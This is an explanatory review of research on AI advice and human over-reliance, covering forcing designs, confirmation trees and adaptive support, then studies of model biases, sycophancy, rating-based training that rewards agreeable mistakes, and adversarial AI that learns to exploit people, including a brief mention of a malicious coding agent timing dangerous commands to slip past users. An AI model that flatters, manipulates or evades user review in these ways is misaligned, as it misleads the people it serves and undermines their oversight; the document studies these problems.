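Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation may mean only that people who trust an AI follow it more often. On average, participants rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing designs and 3.78 with simple explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex.

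The benefits also varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, so the gap appeared mainly when they also had to choose the best replacement. Safeguards that require more thinking may therefore do less for users who are less inclined to think.

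### When an explanation is worth checking

In most experiments, explanations have left over-reliance on AI unchanged or increased it, although designers hoped they would help users notice bad reasoning and reject the conclusion without any forcing. One account is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to examine an explanation by weighing effort against benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a meal gains little from a list of ingredients whose calories they must also estimate.

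This is the rule from rational inattention, applied to advice. A user checks the advice if

chance that it is wrong × loss from a wrong decision > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a mistake loses the user 10 points, and a check catches every mistake. Checking is then worth up to 2 points of effort. If doing the task alone takes 1 point of effort, the user can check the advice without an explanation. If it takes 6, the user will check only if an explanation brings the effort of checking below 2, so an explanation that takes 5 points to follow makes no difference.

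Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by asking participants to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in 50 × 50 mazes.

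Four more studies supported the same account. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check, such as a highlighted route rather than written directions like "left, up, right". Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, much as pay made people more willing to say "I don't know" in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

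When an AI explains its answer with a route that goes through a wall, anyone who follows the route can see that the answer is wrong. Explanations don't usually expose errors this clearly. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used explanations that were true even when the advice was wrong. Participants chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. If the person wanted to become more flexible, the AI might wrongly favour running because it "maximizes the intensity the person is capable of exerting". A participant who checks that statement finds it correct, and may accept the bad advice with more confidence.

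Explanations from language models are often hard to check. A model can support a wrong conclusion with accurate but irrelevant facts, so the user has to work out whether the facts answer the question. For advice about a drug, a link to the exact passage in its instructions is more useful, because the user can quickly see whether the passage supports the advice.

The rule also predicts that users will check less as advisers improve. If the AI in the example were wrong only 2% of the time, checking would be worth 0.2 points of effort, and checking even a good explanation might take more. Skipping the check would then be sensible for a user who bears the loss from a wrong answer, but not necessarily for a doctor whose patient bears it.

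### Questions about the AI's plan

Language models often produce a plan before they carry out a long task, and the user can correct the plan before relying on the result. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help users find mistakes. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the five contained planted errors.

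One group had to identify the assumptions behind the steps of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if an important step were different. A third group did both tasks, and a control group did neither. Over-reliance was lowest in the group that identified assumptions and highest in the group that imagined changes, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, and doing both tasks was no better than identifying assumptions alone.

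Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and its results conflict with their main finding. In the model, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with no questions. But the model ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw data. It also estimates that participants did better on drafts with errors, although they did worse in the raw data. The researchers may have accidentally modelled inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, looking for assumptions did beat having no questions, and the result is stronger than they report. Otherwise, the questions may have made feedback less accurate.

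The difference between the two kinds of question would make sense if users check only what is easy to check. For each step, participants chose from assumptions written by GPT-4o, one of them false, which gave them specific statements to compare with the task. The questions about changes asked them to imagine a different plan, which takes thought but may not lead them to the error in the actual plan. Participants still found these questions more helpful. Overall, the questions added no obvious burden, since the groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work.

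### Deciding first, and advice without an answer

Asking users to decide before they see the AI's advice gives them practice and keeps the advice from anchoring their judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. But users become attached to their own answers. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who had already made a choice seldom switched to a correct answer that contradicted it. Deciding first therefore works better for users who are about as accurate as the AI than for users who are much less accurate.

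An adviser can also withhold its answer completely. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues describe one proposal in which the adviser turns its explanation into a question. For example, it might ask which of the listed activities would make the person more flexible, instead of stating that pilates improves flexibility. The user has to connect the fact to the decision, and may notice that a connection is missing. This works only if the user knows enough to answer, since someone who has never heard of pilates needs to be told what it does.

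Another proposal, which the same researchers credit to Miller, has the user make an initial decision before the adviser presents evidence for and against it. This would help in the exercise example, because the user would read that running is intense but does little for flexibility, instead of getting a single conclusion they could accept without reading the evidence. But it doubles the reading and leaves the user to weigh the two sides, which may be what they do worst. Presenting both sides at equal length can also make a clear case look close.

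Withholding the answer does not necessarily reduce over-reliance either. Among participants low in need for cognition in the exercise study, those who received only an explanation followed the AI's mistakes more often than those who also received a recommendation. The explanation-only group may have worked out what the AI was suggesting and trusted the conclusion because they had reached it themselves.

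### Keeping the two judgements apart

All these methods rely on the user to recognise bad advice. Berger and colleagues propose an alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which users never see advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without knowing the AI's answer.

They tested it by recombining answers from the ten datasets described earlier. Two concerned skin cancer, and two concerned growths found during colonoscopy, one with expert doctors and the other with less experienced ones. Three contained reviews of beer, books and hotels, and the other three covered deepfake videos, news headlines and rearrest. In every dataset, the tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.5.

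If all three judgements are independent and the two people are equally accurate, the tree's accuracy is

pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

where p is each person's accuracy and q is the AI's. Take the earlier example of a user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 560. They disagree in 380, and the second person settles 266 of these correctly, for a total of 826. The user with ordinary advice got 798 right. The tree therefore adds 28 correct decisions in exchange for 380 second opinions, or about one for every 14.

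In the real data, the tree succeeded by using more of the AI's correct answers, though it was worse than advised users at rejecting wrong ones. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the wrong advice directly kept their own answer 80% of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong evidently often mislead people too. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

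Ordinary advice does better than the tree when users are good at telling right advice from wrong. In the example, a user who followed 80% of correct advice and 40% of incorrect advice would get 836 cases right, ten more than with the tree. Ordinary advice can also do better when people know little about the task, because the tree makes the outcome depend on their poor judgement. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with advice that came with explanations or other information in 16 experimental conditions. The tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three were from the hotel reviews, where people's own judgement was barely better than chance.

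A very accurate AI creates the same problem. Under the formula, the tree beats the AI alone only if

q/(1 − q) < [p/(1 − p)]²

so the AI's odds of being right must be lower than the square of the person's. For people who are right 70% of the time, this means that the AI must be right less than about 84% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the tree reaches 89%, and people who simply accepted every answer would reach 95%. As AI improves, the tree will suit fewer tasks unless the people in it are also very accurate.

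The choice of second person therefore matters. The weakest third of people did 17 points better with a tiebreaker from the strongest third than with AI advice, but about one point worse with a tiebreaker from the weakest third. A hospital could have a junior doctor and the AI judge every scan and call on a senior doctor only when they disagree, but nobody in the original experiments worked this way. A junior doctor who knows that a colleague may review the case might take less care, and when the junior doctor and the AI make the same mistake, no senior doctor reviews it.

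### Choosing the help to suit the person

Since users and cases differ, an adviser could switch between kinds of help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a system to do this with reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions lead to the highest reward. Their system could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, let the user ask for advice, or give no help. They defined the reward as

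reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

Accuracy now is 1 if the user's current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy later is scored the same way for a future question on the same topic. Setting λ to 0 trains the system to produce correct decisions, and setting it to 1 trains it to teach.

The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people who received the four kinds of help more or less at random. The system used these data to estimate which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the user's need for cognition, initial knowledge and recent performance, the topic, and whether the AI was right. Two experiments, with 316 and 964 new participants, then compared the trained systems with fixed kinds of help.

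People made more accurate decisions with the system trained for accuracy than when they got a recommendation and explanation every time. Some groups using this system were also more accurate than the AI alone, which is rare. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the system, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

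These gains depended on information that a real adviser would not have. In the experiments, the researchers told the system whether the AI was right, a simplification they call unrealistic. A news item from Harvard's engineering school instead describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence. The system learned to give advice mostly when the AI was right and to withhold it when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two options, a system that knew whether the AI was right could have recommended the correct one every time. The experiments show that withholding advice at the right times can prevent over-reliance, but a real system would have to use an imperfect measure of confidence and would probably gain less.

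People low in need for cognition asked to see available advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it. Many users will therefore rarely see advice if they have to press a button to reveal it. This protects them when the AI is likely to be wrong, but also makes them miss advice that is likely to be right.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues) proposes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the user and learns which form of support to offer. It doesn't need a personality questionnaire, but the user receives some unsuitable help while the tool learns.

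### Speed, accuracy, learning and enjoyment

An AI system trained for accuracy may not help users build skill. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition performed better later if they had used a system trained for learning rather than one trained for accuracy. In the second, people made significantly less accurate decisions with the learning system than with the accuracy system, and they did not learn significantly more. The learning system did not teach people significantly more in either experiment than showing them a recommendation and explanation each time.

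A third system gave equal weight to both aims. On each aim, its users did not differ significantly from users of the system trained specifically for that aim. This is encouraging, but it partly reflects how little the systems differed in what people learned. A later version of the paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), points to a shortage of good teaching methods. The researchers knew of only one technique with evidence that it helped people learn, explanation without a recommendation, and that evidence came from a single study.

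Learning did not seem to make the task less enjoyable. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition who learned more also enjoyed the task more. This is a correlation, and people may simply enjoy what they are good at. Users' opinions were a poor guide to how well a system taught them. In the second experiment, people high in need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy system than from the learning system, although their test results did not differ significantly.

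The reward in these experiments did not include enjoyment or time, and leaving out time favours methods that slow people down. A designer could subtract a penalty for each minute, but someone would have to decide how many minutes a correct answer is worth. An emergency doctor may need a recommendation immediately, while a trainee reviewing old cases can work without one. The same person may do both kinds of work on the same day, so the weight given to time should depend on the decision as well as the user.

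### Building skill or wearing it away

A boost is help that improves a person's own ability to decide, so its effect should last after the help ends. The gynaecologists who learned to turn percentages into counts received a boost, because they could interpret the next test result without an adviser. Levy and Sarne's gradual bidding advice raised profits but was not a boost, because the bids people entered before seeing it never improved. A designer can check whether advice is a boost by removing the adviser and testing the user.

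By that test, people do not learn much from ordinary AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people who received recommendations with explanations did not learn from them, and others in which such help made people overconfident about doing similar tasks alone. In their own second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations. This evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.04), because comparing all six kinds of help showed no significant difference in learning. The same people also followed more of the AI's mistakes, so the help they learned most from made their current decisions worse when the AI was wrong.

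Fifteen-minute experiments cannot show whether years of advice erode a professional's skill. Berger and colleagues review research on longer use and find mixed results. Early studies in education suggest that students learn less when they use AI as a crutch, and people who rely on satellite navigation are slower to learn their way around. Other studies found benefits when people used AI only some of the time or tried to solve the problem themselves first. These results fit the explanation that people keep the skills they practise.

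Losing skill also weakens the safeguards. If the accuracy of the people in the earlier tiebreaker example fell from 70% to 60%, the tree's accuracy would drop from 83% to 74%, below the 80% that the AI achieves alone. The tree does give people practice, because the first person judges every case without help. Where users normally see advice, an employer could withhold it on a random sample of low-risk cases. This would keep users in practice and let the employer see whether their unaided accuracy was falling in time to do something about it.

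## Flattery, shared bias and manipulation

Explanations and forced pauses can help users catch advice that looks wrong to them, but they help much less when the advice is wrong in a way users already find convincing. This can happen because the adviser shares the user's biases, or because its training rewarded it for telling people what they want to hear. It can also be deliberate, since anyone who can predict a user's mistakes can exploit them.

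### Biases in the adviser

Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. They could ask an adviser "Should I leave the call and help?" or "Should I stay on the call rather than help?" Both questions are about the same choice, so an adviser that answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other. Language models tend to answer "no" to both.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found this by comparing models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports results for the four models in the study, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. On everyday dilemmas inspired by a Reddit forum, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for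 the models.

The models also exaggerated omission bias, the human tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before. Their advice therefore depends heavily on what the user is already doing.

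Cheung and colleagues suspect that these biases come from the later stage of training, when companies teach a model what they and its users consider good behaviour. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could also change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". This makes the exact size of any measured bias uncertain, but it adds to the practical problem, because a user cannot tell which trivial detail has shaped the answer.

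Users see the answer to only one version of their question, so they are unlikely to notice when another version would get a conflicting answer. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people judge AI moral advice one response at a time rather than relying on the adviser's past performance. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though bad reasons could make it less persuasive. An advice system could ask the model both versions of the question and tell the user when the answers conflict.

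### Financial judgement in larger models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal biases in people, and asked each question 100 times. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The other six concerned preferences, such as willingness to take risks, and they judged these answers by expected utility, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk.

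Larger and newer models answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered mostly rationally on all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On questions about preferences, however, larger and newer models answered more like humans. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

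Kahneman and Tversky devised a preference question with two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between a certain total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second. An adviser with the same tendency could recommend caution or risk depending on whether a bank's brochure described a plan as gains or losses.

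Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power improve a model's beliefs, while training on human feedback makes its preferences more human. They did not test this explanation, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. In the experiment described earlier, the newer GPT-5.2 almost always chose the gamble with the higher expected value, which does not seem to fit the trend toward more human preferences.

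Bini and colleagues also showed six of the models charts of random series and asked them to forecast the next values. Each series followed the rule

next value = ρ × current value + random change

where ρ (rho) measures how much of today's departure from the average carries over. If ρ is 0.2 and a shop's sales are 100 above average this month, the best forecast for next month is 20 above average. A person who thinks ρ is 0.6 will forecast 60. People typically overestimate ρ, and so did the smaller models. The larger models were nearly correct about the next value but overestimated ρ when they forecast five steps ahead.

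A shop owner whose sales forecast is too optimistic after one good month may ask a model that shares this bias for a second opinion and get the same mistake back. Their agreement would make the forecast look more reliable without making it more accurate.

These biases are hard to remove with instructions. Telling the models to think like a rational investor increased rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. On three of the preference questions, Bini and colleagues also gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29%. Even removing every human bias might not produce a good adviser, a point Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make in the title of *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. For instance, a model that optimized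 only for average returns could recommend an investment that puts a family's home at risk.

### How training can select for hidden mistakes

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. Raters score or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. This works well for reducing mistakes that raters notice, but it can increase the number they miss.

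Suppose 70% of a model's draft answers are right and 20% contain a mistake that raters notice. The remaining 10% contain a mistake they miss because the answer agrees with what the user already believes. Raters give right answers 7 points out of 10, answers with obvious mistakes 3, and agreeable wrong answers 8. The developer generates several drafts for each question and keeps the one with the highest rating:

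| Drafts per question | Right | Mistake that raters notice | Mistake that raters miss | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 77% | 4% | 19% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.2% | 34% | 7.3 |
| 16 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 7.8 |

Selecting from n drafts produces an agreeable mistake whenever at least one draft contains it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>. Choosing between two drafts makes the answers more accurate, mainly by removing obvious mistakes. Beyond two, adding more drafts lowers accuracy while ratings keep rising, so a developer who looked only at ratings would think the answers were still improving.

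The harm depends on raters liking the mistakes as well as missing them. If raters gave these wrong answers 7 points, the same as right ones, and the developer broke ties at random, the wrong answers would never make up more than 12.5% of those chosen. Better raters would help, but even if they noticed half of the agreeable mistakes, the rest would still make up 56% of the answers chosen from 16 drafts. The effect would be less clear-cut in real training, which adjusts the model instead of choosing among finished drafts and uses ratings that vary from one rater to the next. But stronger training on ratings pushes in the same direction as more drafts.

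### What flattery does to decisions

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied one form of it, approval of what users have done or plan to do. The 11 models they tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

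In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was less approving. People who talked to the more approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply about an imagined conflict.

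Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect, and neither did making it sound warm or machine-like, so labels and a colder tone are unlikely to solve the problem. A preprint of the paper (Cheng et al., 2025) also reports that the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how they might see it. Users still rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Raters with these preferences would give high scores to the agreeable mistakes in the table.

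Both groups talked to a chatbot, so this experiment cannot show whether advice that approves of the user is worse than no advice. It also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

### Evidence that fits the user's guess

An adviser can mislead a user without praising them or saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they see. It uses a version of a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to find the rule behind them. In this version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. If a user guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example, the user can't tell from it that the guess is wrong, because 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the actual rule.

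Say that 10 possible sequences fit the user's guess, 1,000 fit the true rule, which is wider, and the user gives the guess a 20% chance of being right. If the chatbot drew its example at random from all the sequences the actual rule allows, 8-10-12 would have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the guess were right and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the wider rule. The user's odds should then rise from 1:4 to 25:1, a probability of 96%. But the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess and would have done so under either rule, so the example is no evidence and the correct probability is still 20%. Batista and Griffiths prove that users who don't realise this become more certain of their guesses but, on average, get no closer to the truth.

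They then had 557 people try the puzzle with versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot, which gave them new examples over three rounds:

| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose examples that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Chose examples that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
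| Ran the game without further instructions | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one told to confirm their guesses, and both raised their confidence by a similar amount. They did no worse with the chatbot that praised them, which suggests the choice of examples mattered more than the flattering tone. Random examples may have worked best because they showed how varied the permitted sequences were, whereas an example such as 2-8-14 rules out one guess but suggests another narrow one.

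This is a reason for an adviser to look for evidence without starting from the user's theory. Batista and Griffiths mention research showing that people search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" when they could search for "caffeine health effects". An adviser asked about the risks can run the search for "caffeine health effects".

### Flattering advice can still inform

The largest experiment on sycophancy and choice, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had a more reassuring result. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, giving money away and predicting stock prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some decided without a chatbot.

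The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet compared with having no chatbot, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

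Information and flattery can move people's views in opposite directions. Suppose one person is inclined to give £20 to charity and another £60. The facts in a conversation move each of them a quarter of the way towards £40, and flattery moves each £3 back towards their original view. They end up at £22 and £58, closer together than they started but further apart than the facts alone would have left them.

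The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit this account. It brought people's positions together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that more approval makes users more confident in their own position. Cheng and colleagues' result looks worse partly because they compared approving advice with more critical advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared it with no advice. The subject may also matter, because people have more reason to want approval in a quarrel than in an investment task.

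Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred an approving chatbot to a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and considered it less useful. People may like some approval but dislike too much, which would explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that, on average, they were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Companies may therefore have little reason to make their models more flattering, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest they also have little reason to make them more critical.

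People's choices can converge without improving. A model with an omission bias, for example, may persuade both someone who wants to change jobs and someone who is undecided to stay in their current jobs. Their choices would converge because of the model's bias. For decisions without a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure cannot distinguish this from better-informed choices.

### Learning to exploit people

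A user model can also help someone exploit the user, as Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second AI system, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a chosen goal. They used the imitation because reinforcement learning takes far more practice than human participants could provide. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

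In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when their choice earned a cent. The adversary aimed to make them favour one square. It decided before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, though one might expect 50% from equal rewards.

The adversary succeeded by placing rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. For example, some people tended to go back to the target after an unsuccessful try at the other square, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it. Each participant was learning sensibly from what the adversary let them see.

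Knowledge of people in particular made a large difference. In simulations with a model that imitated human choices, the adversary achieved 76.4%, while an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58.1% with the same model.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the individual. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. A malicious coding agent could similarly save a dangerous command for late in a session, when users in Anthropic's test blocked fewer such commands.

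The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to repay. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make both sides earn the same. It built trust in the same way but repaid more, which made the final earnings more equal.

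Participants played for cents and had no information from outside the game. A financial adviser cannot decide whether a share price rises, and its user can read the news. But an adviser can often decide which results the user hears about and when, and in the task with the two squares the adversary succeeded by controlling timing alone. The network that imitated people was also tiny, with at most ten memory units, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on a few hundred people per task. A company with millions of conversations could build a much better one.

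### Same mathematics, different goals

Callaway and colleagues, whose nudges lowered the effort of finding useful facts, describe three goals that a designer could give the same algorithm. If P(a) is the chance that the user chooses option a under a particular layout, and U(a) is how good that option is for the user, the algorithm can choose the layout that maximises any of these:

- the chance of a chosen option: P(a*)
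- the quality of the decision: Σ P(a)U(a)
- its quality after effort: Σ P(a)U(a) − average effort

Suppose a bank's adviser helps customers choose between the bank's own fund, worth 40 to a typical customer, and a cheaper rival, worth 60. It can use one of three layouts:

| Layout | Choose the bank's fund | Decision quality | Effort | Quality after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the bank fund's best years | 70% | 46 | 2 | 44 |
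| Full table of fees | 20% | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| One-line summary of fees | 30% | 54 | 3 | 51 |

An algorithm set to promote the bank's fund picks the first layout. One set to produce the best decisions picks the full table, and one set to also account for the customer's effort picks the summary. All three need the same predictions about how customers read and choose, so a better user model makes each more effective. Whether the algorithm helps customers or exploits them depends here on the goal the bank gives it.

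The first goal can still be benign, as in Callaway and colleagues' example of registering as an organ donor. But the formula doesn't include the user's interests, so whether the goal is benign depends on who chose the option and why. When a doctor saves the effort but a patient bears the result, decision quality alone is a better goal than decision quality minus effort. Training on user ratings adds another goal, the user's approval. As the example of the raters showed, pursuing approval can improve decisions at first but eventually make them worse.

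An adviser's method needs separate scrutiny even when its goal is good. An adviser that exaggerates its confidence to improve a user's decision still gives the user a false belief.

### When is influence legitimate?

Thaler and Sunstein popularised nudging in a 2008 book and called their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because designers steer people towards what the designers think is good for them, and libertarian because people can easily choose something else. They justify this by arguing that people often make choices they would not have made with full attention, complete information and more self-control. For someone who always meant to join a savings plan, for example, automatic enrolment does what they wanted.

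This requires someone to decide which choices are errors. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2019) lists conditions that defenders of nudging accept, including that the designer knows and acts on the preferences of the people affected. This condition is hard for an AI adviser to meet because behaviour alone cannot show whether a smoker enjoys smoking or has failed to stop, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. An adviser that nudges the smoker to quit is relying on something besides behaviour, perhaps the smoker's own statement or only the designer's opinion.

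Consent offers a partial answer. A smoker who asks for a reminder whenever they buy cigarettes has decided for themselves what counts as a mistake. But their permission covers that reminder, not every form of pressure that might work. They should also be able to withdraw it, since people change their minds about their goals.

Defenders of nudging reply that no presentation is neutral, so choosing a helpful one is no less respectful than leaving it to chance. This is a good reply to the demand that an adviser have no influence at all, but it does not justify unlimited influence. The task with the two squares also needed some schedule of rewards, but nobody had to search for the one that exploited people most effectively.

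*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* argues, against a common criticism, that nudges need not bypass people's reasoning, because the heuristics they work through are often good rules. An employee who takes the first acceptable dish in a cafeteria is choosing sensibly, and can still walk on to look for something better. But a designer can take advantage of good reasoning too. If the cafeteria moves its most profitable dish to the front, following that rule now benefits the owner. An adviser's influence is therefore not necessarily acceptable just because users were thinking rationally.

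Disclosure is a common safeguard. Under one version, governments use only nudges they would defend in public. Disclosure lets journalists, regulators and competitors object, but it may help individual users less, because they cannot easily tell how much a conflict of interest has affected the advice. Disclosure made no difference in the University of Bayreuth's savings experiment.

A boost avoids some of these problems because it helps users whatever they want to achieve. But the people who design nudges may have a reason not to offer boosts. In Hertwig and Ryall's model, a policymaker who can permanently remove a person's bias at no cost may decline to, even when removing it would benefit both of them now, because the bias could be useful later.

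The same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose a bank would gain 2 units of goodwill this month by teaching a customer to compare fees. There is also a 10% chance that next month the bank will want to sell the customer a bad product, and its ability to nudge them would then be worth 30 units. Keeping that ability is worth 3 units on average, so the bank does better by waiting, and next month it faces the same calculation. It would teach the customer immediately only if the chance of such a conflict were below about 7%. The customer would therefore go untaught even though their interests conflict with the bank's in only one month out of ten.

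### Company rules and European law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. A separate clause prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely, whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's aim or only its effect.

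Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a stricter standard that does not require a minimum level of harm. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Under the constitution's disclosure test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. The constitution also rejects flattery, and accepts users' reliance on Claude only where they would approve of it on reflection.

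OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The versions from late 2025 tell models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, whether through manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. They also tell models not to flatter users, and not to change the facts in an answer to suit how a user phrased the question.

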